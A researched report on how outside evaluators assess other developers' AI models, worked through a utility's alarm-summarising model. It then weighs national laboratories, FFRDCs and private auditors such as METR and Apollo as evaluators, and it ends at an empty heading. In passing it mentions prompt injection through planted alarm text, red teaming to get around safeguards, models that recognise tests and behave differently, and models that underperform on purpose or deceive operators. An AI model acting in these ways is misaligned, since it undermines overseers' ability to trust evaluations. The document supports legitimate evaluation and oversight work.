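# AI-assisted risk assessment of other developers' AI models, and government laboratories as neutral evaluators

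## What it takes to assess someone else's AI model

A third-party model is an AI model that someone other than its developer assesses. Most organisations that use AI buy it from a developer, so they and their regulators have to find out whether the model is safe enough and does the job they want it for. Whoever does this work is the evaluator. In AI-assisted assessment, the evaluator uses ordinary software, other AI models and sometimes supercomputers to do parts of the work.

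### Risk and fitness for purpose

Risk assessment means finding what could go wrong (the hazards), then estimating how likely each hazard is and how severe the harm would be. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) AI risk framework, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses and costs $1 million has an expected cost of $100 per use, and so does a fault that occurs once in 100 uses and costs $10,000. Few people would treat those faults alike, which is a good reason to report likelihood and severity separately.

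Fitness for purpose is whether a model does a stated job well and reliably enough under stated conditions, so it can't be assessed until someone specifies the job. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes the underlying idea from international standards, under which validation requires objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of "a specific intended use or application".

A model can pass a check for misuse and still be unfit for its job. For example, a small language model (an AI that produces text) with little knowledge of chemistry or hacking might pass the misuse check because it refuses dangerous requests and could not help an attacker much if it complied. But if the same model summarises alarms from a power grid and leaves out the one circuit-breaker trip that explains the other 200 alarms, it fails the fitness check. The two checks overlap once the model is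 in service, because an operator who relies on that summary faces a new hazard.

Developers add safeguards to their models, meaning training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and filters that block them. Red teaming is testing a system by deliberately attacking or misusing it, for instance by writing prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards.

### Six steps, for a grid operator's alarms

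Suppose an electricity utility wants to use a vendor's language model to summarise alarms for its grid operators. Equipment in the field sends the control room short lines of text, such as "ALPHA STATION LINE BETA 500 KV OVERLOAD 105 MVA LIMIT 100MVA" (Kelly, 2024, *Control Room of the Future*). In a flood of alarms, these can arrive at 1,000 an hour, according to Kroposki (2025) in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. Kroposki's employer, the National Laboratory of the Rockies, is one of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories and has built an alarm tool called SEA-IT on generative AI. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, has built another, aLLarMa, which it presented in a public webinar (EPRI, 2026).

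No single standard sets out the six steps that follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a January 2026 draft, covers setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) follows a similar order for outside evaluators. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. Both concern testing, so the hazard list and the final judgement have to come from ordinary risk management. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, offers a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals.

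An assessment begins with a written statement of how the model will be used. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other agencies, includes a worked example of such a statement for an AI system that should predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It lists the people affected, a cap on the share of network capacity the system may use, and targets, including 25% less downtime. The utility's own statement might specify that during an alarm flood the model summarises the last ten minutes for a certified operator and identifies the equipment that failed first, that it proposes no switching, and that it has no connection to the controls. It also needs a maximum acceptable error rate, such as one summary in 1,000 that omits the initiating event. Operators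 and engineers write such statements today. A language model can draft one and find similar incidents in the logs, but people who will answer for the error rate have to set it.

Next come the hazards. CISA supplies a starting list:

- hallucination, when a model makes up a plausible but false answer;
- prompt injection, when a model takes planted text for an instruction;
- erroneous alarms that distract operators;
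- drift, as conditions move away from the training data;
- overreliance, when operators miss whatever the AI misses.

Staff then assign a likelihood and a severity to each hazard. According to the same guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, so the utility uses them only for summaries. EPRI listed basic suggested actions among aLLarMa's updates for 2026, and if a vendor made an update like that, the utility would need to revisit its statement of use. An AI could quickly extend the hazard list from published incidents, but someone would have to tell it that two of this utility's substations have nearly the same name.

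Each hazard needs a test that would expose it. To test for omissions, the utility needs past alarm floods whose causes it knows, and to test for prompt injection, it needs an alarm with an instruction planted in its text field. Kelly's team, working with Australia's electricity market operator, found a subtler case in which a breaker that opens for planned work can look like one that opens in a fault, so the tool needs data on planned outages.

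Good test material is scarce. Operators on that project marked by hand which alarms belonged to real events, and software added a second set of labels based on a 30-minute window on either side of each logged event. The resulting test set held 82 records, 16 of them from events. The team's classifier, a small neural network and not a language model, labelled about 93% of the records correctly. A program that labelled every record "no event" would have scored 80%. The classifier's six or so errors could all have been missed events, which would be more than a third of the 16, and the accuracy figure alone would not reveal this. Kelly acknowledges that the sample was small and asks for more labelled data.

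AI can help here by generating large numbers of synthetic alarm floods. In an earlier stage of the Australian work, published by CSIRO, the national science agency, researchers developed their algorithms on 5.8 million synthetic alarms before trying them on real ones. But synthetic floods contain only what their designers thought to include, and Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, lists extreme cases absent from the AI's training data as one of the hurdles to using AI on the grid.

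Software already does much of the fourth step, running the tests. EPRI tests models on its own set of power-industry questions using Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body. EPRI Journal describes several trials per model, with confidence intervals. Repetition matters because developers usually build some randomness into language models, so one correct summary does not guarantee the next. CISA advises starting on dedicated test equipment, moving to realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then going into live operation. Red-teamers still devise many attacks by hand. An auditor model, an AI that plans and carries out tests of another model (the target model), could take over some of this work by choosing each new attack based on the last result.

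The difficulty of the fifth step, grading, depends on the product's design. *Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring* (2026) describes a grid tool in which the language model only turns an operator's question into a database query, and fixed checks evaluate the numbers. Ordinary software can grade most of what this tool does. Free-text summaries are harder to grade because they have no single right answer. In *AlertGuardian* (2026), a study of an alert tool for cloud-computing systems, researchers checked summaries against incident reports to see whether each one correctly called for action, and the best version did so 98.5% of the time. But they needed two engineers to score the summaries for relevance and usefulness from 1 to 5, and the cost of manual labelling limited the test to one dataset.

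A judge model, an AI that grades the target model's behaviour, could do such scoring in bulk. The International Network wants evaluators to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can bias an assessment towards what is easy to score automatically. On a question set that 94 specialists wrote and reviewed for EPRI, the leading models of late 2025 scored about 83% to 86% on multiple choice and about 27 percentage points lower on open-ended questions (EPRI, 2026). Newer models will have changed those figures, but an evaluator who tested only with multiple choice would have been too optimistic, because a control room needs open-ended answers.

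In the last step, someone compares the results with the figure set at the start and decides whether the benefit justifies the remaining risk. NIST's framework deliberately leaves the acceptable level of risk to organisations, their regulators and society. An AI can assemble the evidence and draft the report, but a person should make the decision because an AI cannot bear the consequences. In *eGridGPT*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) similarly leave the final decision on any grid action to a human operator because their AI assistant is not legally accountable. Approval can be gradual. The utility might let the model write up incidents after a shift, where errors are easy to catch, before allowing its summaries onto a live screen. CISA would also have the utility set a level of performance below which the control room goes back to its old alarm display.

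### Levels of access

How much of this an evaluator can do depends on what the developer hands over.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can establish | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface: it sends inputs and reads outputs | How the product behaves as sold, and whether known attacks work | Whether a refusal hides an ability; whether the developer has since changed the model |
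| A version with safeguards reduced | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
| The weights: the numbers that make up the trained model | How one fixed version behaves over as many tests as the evaluator's computers can run; how easily retraining strips out safeguards; what happens inside the model as it answers | What the developer trained it on; how the finished product behaves with the vendor's filters around it |
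| Internal documents: training records, test results, incident reports | Whether test questions had leaked into the training data; which faults the developer already knows about | Whether the documents are accurate and complete |

Evaluators can answer some questions using only the public interface. If a model follows an instruction planted in the text it is summarizing, even once, they know that the attack works. But if it ignores such instructions in a thousand summaries, a different attack might still work.

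A version with reduced safeguards matters most to a government worried about cyberattacks or weapons. It matters less to the utility, which has a good deal more interest in the weights. According to Kroposki, North American rules on protecting critical infrastructure currently prohibit cloud services in this setting, so the model would have to run on the utility's own machines. EPRI designed aLLarMa to run either on a utility's own machines with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, or through a private cloud connected to a developer's interface. Having the weights also lets the utility know that it is running the same version it tested.

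Documents are harder to get. NIST cautions that a developer may not disclose how it measured risk, and may measure it differently from the buyer. CISA recommends a contract that requires the vendor to disclose information such as where it hosts its models, and to report signs that the AI can give improper advice.

Evaluators need realistic test data as well as access to the model. Security rules barred Kelly's team from using any language model on the market operator's real alarms, even for testing, so the team tested its prototype on synthetic ones. The prototype gave broadly accurate answers to prepared questions but could not handle freely typed ones.

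### Why experts cannot check every model by hand

Edmon Begoli directs the Center for AI Security Research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*, Begoli says that people need "months and months" for assessment and analysis, while an organisation may have to deploy in one month. Begoli's centre has an interest in this claim because it builds tools to close that gap, including Photon, which tests models on supercomputers. The claim is also based on practical experience rather than measurement.

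Simple arithmetic still supports it. Suppose the utility lists 12 hazards, writes 50 scenarios for each and runs every scenario ten times. That makes 6,000 summaries. At five minutes each, grading alone takes 500 hours, about three months of one engineer's time, and a second grader doubles that time. The utility may have to repeat much of the work for a new version of the model, a second vendor or a second use. People have to state the use and make the judgement only once per assessment, but the steps in between are repeated many times, and software can most readily take over those steps.

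### Who does the assessing, and who decides

Government laboratories are publicly funded technical bodies that can test AI models. They include UK AISI, national laboratories such as Oak Ridge, and CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was called CAISI until 2026. Some assess more than the model itself. For example, ORNL's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes assessments at Oak Ridge that include hardware, data supply chains and human processes.

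Private evaluators are companies and non-profit groups, such as METR, that test models they did not build. Developers also test their own models, and they have the fullest access but a commercial stake in the result.

An evaluator reports findings and leaves a regulator to decide what to do about them. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead evaluations, and mentions no power to approve or forbid a model. In the utility's case, an evaluator might report that the model left out the initiating event in 4 of 6,000 summaries. The utility and the bodies that enforce grid reliability would then decide whether a control room may use a model with that error rate.

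## The case for government laboratories as evaluators

A regulator with no testing staff of its own could rely on a developer's results, hire a private evaluator or turn to a government laboratory. In the United States, supporters of the last option usually mean the Department of Energy (DOE) national laboratories. Their argument starts from distrust of developers' tests of their own models. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a September 2026 letter from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to congressional leaders, which said, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

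### The argument

An evaluator that works for a regulator should have no product to protect. It also needs enough computing power to test a large model thoroughly, enough knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer, and a record of keeping other people's secrets. Developers have products to protect, private evaluators seldom have classified knowledge of weapons, and regulators seldom own supercomputers. On this view, only the national laboratories meet all four requirements.

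Laboratory and DOE leaders made most of these points in 2023. Stevens, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *AI for Science, Energy and Security*, cited the most capable computers, responsibility for US nuclear security and the world's largest output of classified and unclassified scientific data. Helena Fu, a DOE official, stressed the same computers and data in testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2023). David Turk, then deputy energy secretary, said in Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023) that the laboratories "work for all the other agencies" as well as DOE.

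DOE was also asking for money at the time. *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023) describes the groundwork for an AI programme that might cost several billion dollars. Even so, most of the claims are easy to check, and the laboratories do have the computers and the secret information. It is less clear that having them is a reason for the laboratories to evaluate models for regulators.

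### What each premise supports

The best of the four reasons to use government laboratories is their access to classified knowledge. Grading a model's answer about the design of a nuclear weapon requires knowing whether the answer is right, and US law keeps that knowledge secret. Even the questions may be classified, because a well-chosen question reveals which step is hard. An evaluator without security clearances therefore can't write or grade such a test.

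Access to secrets is a much weaker reason to use government laboratories outside weapons testing. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Senate committee aide suggests that tests on biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while a third party might be suited to testing whether AI agents deceive their operators. Secrets would not help with the utility's alarm summaries. Several national laboratories employ power engineers, which would be a better reason for a grid regulator to consult them.

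DOE's Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan are exascale machines, each capable of at least a billion billion calculations a second. They matter less to the case for the laboratories than their size suggests, because testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group in Washington, estimates that an evaluation body would need millions of dollars' worth of computing a year. Building an industry-scale model can cost tens or hundreds of millions. A private evaluator with a decent budget could rent the computing it needs. But a laboratory's own machines are hard to replace when the test is classified, because staff can run the model and the questions on the same closed system.

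National laboratories sell no competing models, which is a good reason to prefer them to developers as evaluators. However, the same is true of universities, non-profit groups and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, so it is no reason to choose a national laboratory over them. A body that sells no models may also still build them. The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a Senate bill, would have directed DOE to develop "best-in-class" foundation models, the large general-purpose kind that developers sell. Stevens and colleagues count strong ties with technology companies among DOE's advantages, but a regulator might see those ties as a conflict of interest.

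The last premise is that the laboratories can keep developers' secrets. Developers have good reason to worry, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. The laboratories have guarded weapons designs for decades, and their cleared staff and closed networks should reassure a company more than a start-up's office would. However, according to the findings in the Department of Energy AI Act, about 40,000 foreign citizens, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia, had access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology in the 2023 fiscal year. Much of that was presumably access to open science, so the figure does not show that weights would leak, but a developer should ask which building and network would hold its model.

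Secrecy also has a drawback for the regulator. If a laboratory finds in a classified test that a model is dangerous, the developer may not be allowed to see the questions, and outside scientists cannot repeat the test.

The argument is strongest when an assessment needs all four assets, such as a test of whether a model can help with nuclear weapons. Most assessments that buyers and regulators want don't need all four, and for those the laboratories are one candidate among several.

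### From a research plan to a testing role

The laboratories' main statement on AI, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, by Carter, Feddema and colleagues, is a plan for using AI in DOE's own work, not for examining other developers' models. It was published in 2023, following a series of workshops in 2022. Its chapters cover fast approximations to physical simulations, self-driving laboratories, computer chips and staffing, among other topics. None of the 19 chapter titles mentions testing, evaluation or assurance.

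The passages that bear on assurance are in the summary, where Carter and colleagues write of a pressing need for scientific grounding in validation, accuracy, bias and data security. They add that DOE's assets are "uniquely suited to address new, AI-related challenges faced by society today". That claim is about research, and they do not conclude there that DOE should examine a company's model on a regulator's behalf. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who helped lead the project, was also talking about building AI when he called DOE "the natural leader for developing trustworthy, responsible AI" in a statement that Business Wire carried. DOE staff then drew on the plan in briefings to Congress, including one for the whole Senate, according to Physics Today's *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress*.

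Evaluation became a separate theme in September 2023. According to Nextgov, Stevens argued that month that someone needed to assess the risks of existing models at scale, and that this might require other AI systems. Oak Ridge National Laboratory also founded the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) that month, with the stated aim of objective scientific analysis of AI's vulnerabilities, threats and risks. CAISER began with cybersecurity, biometrics (such as identifying people by their faces or fingerprints), satellite and map intelligence, and the control of nuclear proliferation. Its first partners included research arms of the Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security. Both agencies buy and use AI, so CAISER started out closer to a technical adviser for government customers than to an inspector for a regulator.

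A formal division of labour followed in 2024, when the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Department of Commerce signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* on AI safety. Commerce acted through NIST, which then housed the US AI Safety Institute. The institute was renamed CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026.

DOE leads classified and unclassified testing of models for nuclear and radiological threats. It also carries out classified and unclassified tests for chemical and biological threats, but Commerce leads the unclassified ones. Commerce also leads unclassified evaluations of other effects on national security, public safety, the economy and society, including cyberattacks, autonomy and loss of control. Commerce negotiates access to models on behalf of both departments, so developers don't have to negotiate with each one separately.

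The agreement places conditions on Commerce's use of the laboratories' assets. DOE promises its best effort, within existing processes, to meet Commerce's requests for time on its supercomputers. It can share classified results only with Commerce staff who have clearances and a need to know. Commerce could therefore obtain a model for testing but have very few staff who are allowed to read the results.

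The memorandum gives neither department the lead on classified tests of cyberattack skills, although these skills have since become a central worry about new models.

The memorandum creates no legal obligations between the two departments and transfers no money. It runs for five years, until August 2029, but either department can leave on 30 days' notice. It cites as background President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation did not end the agreement, because its legal authority comes from older statutes. The memorandum does not require developers to hand over their models.

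### Three bills for a DOE role

Only Congress could add compulsion, and senators have proposed three quite different roles for DOE.

| Bill | DOE's job | Developers' duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy AI Act (2024) | Evaluate and reduce AI risks relevant to its own missions; build its own models | None | Reported to the full Senate in November 2024; lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 |
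| TEST AI Act (2025) | Lend NIST facilities and staff for a trial of ways to measure AI that federal agencies use | None | Introduced in May 2025 and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Test the most heavily trained models and advise Congress | Take part, and supply code, training data and weights on request | Introduced in September 2025; its sponsors were still seeking a vote a year later |

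The Department of Energy AI Act, from Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, would have required DOE to draw up a list of AI risks. The final version has nine entries, from help with nuclear weapons to deceiving a human operator. Evaluation was a small part of a large research bill that also provided for at least eight new AI centres at national laboratories and 500 new researchers. The committee's amended text dropped the original authorisation of $2.4 billion a year. DOE's claim to neutrality would have been weaker if it had both built foundation models and tested those of private companies.

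The *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (TEST AI Act) puts NIST in charge and DOE in a supporting role. Within two years NIST would build testbeds, facilities for rigorous and repeatable tests, to try out measurement standards. A working group of at most ten people would first propose the standards, which would cover reliability, privacy and data leakage, among others. The group would also have to cover the uses for which a system is suitable, so this bill comes closest to addressing fitness for purpose. Four of its five sponsors come from states with national laboratories. One of them, Jim Risch of Idaho, says in *Risch, Luján Introduce Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2025) that Idaho National Laboratory is already a leader in AI. The American Institute of Physics' page on the *TEST AI Act* lists no action after the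 bill's introduction.

Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) goes much further. It covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. DOE would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. A developer that refused to take part, or withheld what DOE asked for, could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* quotes Blumenthal as wanting a federal body to be "on the lookout".

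The bill does not require models to pass the evaluation, though. A developer complies by taking part and supplying materials. DOE then reports the risks it found, and the model could still go on sale even if the report were very unfavourable. The findings would inform a plan for permanent oversight, due within 360 days and updated every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

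Two features of the bill weaken the case for the laboratories. DOE would have to collect data on the likelihood of a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and labour markets, and neither supercomputers nor weapons secrets are much use for that. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) notes that the bill also provides no new funding. It reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn joined the bill in March 2026 and suggests that a subcommittee chair's support might get it considered. The bill had not had a vote by mid-September, and the Speaker of the House had signalled that the House would take up no AI legislation before the election recess. Both 2025 bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

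Congress's attention has meanwhile moved to the Department of Commerce. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three serious proposals of December 2026, all of which would place a new AI regulator there. One would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and the other two would rely on independent verification organisations. A national laboratory might still test models for weapons risks for such a regulator, under something like the 2024 memorandum.

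### Assessors between the developer and the deciding agency

FAS has made two proposals that also rely on a publicly funded technical body, but a different one. Both would use federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are research bodies that contractors run for a government sponsor, with limits on outside work. Sixteen of DOE's 17 laboratories are FFRDCs, and other departments have their own.

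The newer proposal responds to Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which set up a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside the agency has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. For example, if some of the secret test tasks leaked into a model's training data, its score would overstate its skill, and only the agency that wrote the test could notice.

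Liu proposes that the Department of Defense designate FFRDCs as assessors. They would sit between the developers and the deciding agencies, and officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The candidates Liu names are a MITRE centre, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, none of which is a DOE laboratory. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu concedes that another layer takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because these centres already have the contracts, secure buildings and staff.

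Liu models the proposal on FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, in which an outside assessor examines a service and an agency then authorises it. Cloud companies normally pay their FedRAMP assessors, so an FFRDC would be more independent of the firm under test, though less independent of the government. All four candidates work for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, and FAS presents their existing relationships with the agencies that run the process as an advantage. But an assessor that depends on the NSA or its parent department for next year's budget may hesitate to call an NSA benchmark faulty. The proposal would be stronger if the sponsoring department had no part in the decision.

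The earlier FAS proposal would create a National AI Laboratory, sponsored by Commerce. Its central argument is that an FFRDC can recruit talent more easily than the civil service because it can pay more and hire faster. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap. But DOE's laboratories already have the same flexibility, and Carter and colleagues complained in 2023 that commercial work was drawing talent away from them, so a flexible contract solves only part of the problem.

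Federal rules require the sponsor of a new FFRDC to show that existing bodies cannot meet the need. FAS therefore argues that centres such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley use AI mainly for scientific discovery, and that the Software Engineering Institute develops capabilities for defence. This argument is a direct objection to the case for the national laboratories, because it means that their large computers and good scientists have mostly been used for work other than evaluating AI models. CAISER and DOE's weapons testing partly answer the objection.

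One FAS paper recommends the Software Engineering Institute as an assessor, but the other finds it unsuited to comprehensive evaluation. They can both be right, because a defence centre may know a great deal about cyberattacks, the subject of the 2026 order, and much less about whether a medical assistant gives harmful advice.

| | Existing FFRDCs as assessors | New National AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
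| Sponsor | Defense | Commerce |
| Scope | Classified tests of cyberattack skills | Measurement, standards, security and export questions for AI in general |
| Start | Could use existing contracts and buildings | About 18 months after the initial announcement, on recent experience |
| Cost | Additional work for existing centres | A few tens of millions of dollars a year for a prototype; a full version might resemble the Software Engineering Institute, with about 700 staff and $130 million a year |

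The new laboratory would have its own conflicts of interest. It would both develop benchmarks and evaluate models, much the same combination that Liu criticises at the NSA, although Commerce officials could make the final decisions. It would also support the promotion of American AI exports, which would give it a reason to judge leniently an American model that sells well abroad.

### The nuclear precedent

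The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, already works with national laboratories in roughly the way that their supporters want for AI. A company that wants a licence must submit its own safety analysis. NRC staff review it and can order a confirmatory analysis of important claims, which is an independent calculation with the NRC's own tools. National laboratories build many of those tools. Oak Ridge develops SCALE, a set of programs that calculate how neutrons behave in nuclear fuel, which radioactive substances build up there and how much heat those substances keep giving off after shutdown. Sandia develops MELCOR, which simulates a severe accident from the loss of cooling to the escape of radioactive material.

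Suppose a company claims that even in a severe accident, a person at the edge of its site would receive less than 25 rem of radiation in any two hours, a figure used in NRC rules. Laboratory analysts use SCALE and the reactor's design data to calculate how much radioactive caesium and how much heat the fuel contains. They enter those numbers into MELCOR, which estimates how much caesium escapes and when. Further calculations convert the release into a dose. The laboratory does not decide whether the reactor gets a licence. If its result is close to the company's, the claim gains support. If it is three times higher, NRC staff ask the company to explain the difference.

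Much of this carries over to AI. The developer does most of the work, so the regulator's few experts can concentrate on the claims that would change the decision. They can apply the same tools to every applicant and compare the results. Laboratory staff routinely handle confidential designs. The evaluator, the applicant and the decision-maker are also separate bodies, as FAS wants for cyberattack tests. The separation is imperfect even for nuclear power. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but the laboratories went to the part that became DOE, which still promotes it.

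The comparison is weakest on the science. SCALE uses well-established equations and measured properties of atoms, and its developers have checked it against hundreds of experiments in which physicists brought nuclear material to the point of a chain reaction. They can therefore estimate the likely error in a new calculation. Nobody has equations that predict how a language model will respond to an untested prompt.

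MELCOR is a closer comparison for AI testing. The severe accidents it models are rare and messy, so its developers rely on experiments with melting fuel and on reconstructions of accidents such as Three Mile Island, and its estimates are much more uncertain. The NRC still finds them useful. That suggests a regulator can work with imperfect tools if it knows roughly how imperfect they are. Nobody has yet established this for most AI tests.

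AI evaluators can run the actual model in a closed environment and let it fail thousands of times, an advantage over nuclear engineers, who cannot repeatedly melt down reactors. But some AI models can tell when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently, whereas a reactor behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching. A developer may also replace a model within months, before a slow confirmatory analysis is finished, while reactor designs stay fixed for years.

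The law also treats reactors and AI models differently. A company that withholds its reactor design gets no licence, so the NRC's analysts can count on having the data they need. Congress hasn't given any American regulator that power over AI models. A laboratory can check a developer's claims only as far as the developer allows, unless the model's weights have been published.

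## The cases for private evaluators, for developers' own testing and for caution about testing

### Private regulators that compete

Some people who distrust developers' tests of their own models don't want a government laboratory to do the testing instead. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators, which would compete to sell oversight to AI companies. Anthropic would be one of the customers. The scheme also appears in an earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

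Under the proposal, the government sets the required outcomes and leaves the methods to private regulators. In banking, for example, it might set a minimum level for consumers' access to credit. Each regulator turns the outcomes into technical requirements, and each AI company chooses among the licensed regulators. Companies will be tempted to choose a lenient one, so Hadfield and Clark propose that the government also test the regulators and be able to suspend or revoke the licence of any that misses the outcomes. Regulators should then compete on cheaper and faster methods rather than on leniency.

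This works only if the government can measure the outcome. A finance ministry can count loans, but if the goal is that no model helps anyone carry out a biological attack, a lax regulator and a careful one will both have perfect records until the first such attack.

*Both eyes open* (2023), which models the scheme with game theory, warns against rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe companies. Suppose a regulator spends $2 million on better tests, and the government pays $5 million for each unsafe company it catches. Once companies learn about the tests, they act safely, so the regulator catches nobody and loses its $2 million. The next year it doesn't invest in better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught. The government would still need some testers of its own to find what the regulators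 missed.

Legislators have since taken up a version of the idea called independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government authorises to check AI models or their developers. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have given a developer with a certificate a defence in court against lawsuits over harm its model caused. This was a strong incentive to use the organisations, but it would have left injured people to bear some of the loss when a certificate was issued carelessly. The bill did not become law. Two of the three federal proposals of December 2026 also rely on such organisations.

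### Auditing the company as well as the model

The most detailed plan for private evaluation comes from AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded to promote outside audits of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors verify the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable models. Several co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, two evaluators that could gain from the proposal.

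Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary specialists, and cannot adapt as fast as the industry changes. They also think it unwise to give one institution most of the power over AI oversight. Governments would still set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones, much as they do in financial auditing.

Recent events at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, support the case for private evaluators. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. A private auditor is less exposed to that kind of pressure, although it has closer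 ties to the companies.

Unlike most testing proposals, the plan by Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. Suppose an auditor concludes that a vendor's main model has good safeguards, but the electricity utility buys a version that the vendor has retrained on alarm logs, with a looser filter so that words such as "trip" and "fault" don't block a summary. The audit would provide little information about that version. The vendor may also guard its public interface well but leave the model's weights exposed to theft on an internal server.

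The plan grades audits by how much confidence they can support, using what it calls AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can establish | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Some mistakes by the company, though the auditor relies heavily on its statements | Possible now |
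| AAL-2 | Months at least; some model internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Whether the company ran a sample of its tests as described; deliberate deception could still escape notice | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any concern | Subtler errors, and some attempts to deceive | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks on models, hardware and management | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

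Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all the most capable models and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the leading companies. They also want governments to require audits when they buy AI. Even after a good audit of the vendor, the utility would still have to run its own tests on alarm summaries.

### METR and Apollo Research

METR is a non-profit group in California that measures how much AI agents can do without human help. It also reviews developers' own risk reports. Brundage and colleagues count its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, looks mainly for deception, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a test.

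METR relies on donations and has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Apollo began with philanthropic grants. Outsiders can seldom see the terms on which evaluators work, because most evaluations are done under confidential contracts that vary by developer. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

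Outside evaluators' access to models varies widely. In late 2025 most had only the access an ordinary customer had, and few had seen a model's internals. METR had more access for its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, including the model's written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions about its training. But because METR had received confidential information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR published it, and they could have objected to its wording.

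Refusing fees protects an evaluator from financial pressure, but it does not help one that needs the same company's permission next year. Evaluators that do take fees may also depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, whose collapses showed what can happen when auditors depend on so few clients. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so their auditors will almost always have few clients. An experiment with pollution auditors in India also suggests that what auditors report depends on who pays them.

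As remedies, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving to a job at a company they have audited. They also propose a non-profit body that would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises financial auditors in the United States. Until such a body exists, the claim that private evaluators are independent rests mostly on their own policies and reputations.

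### The case for developers' own testing

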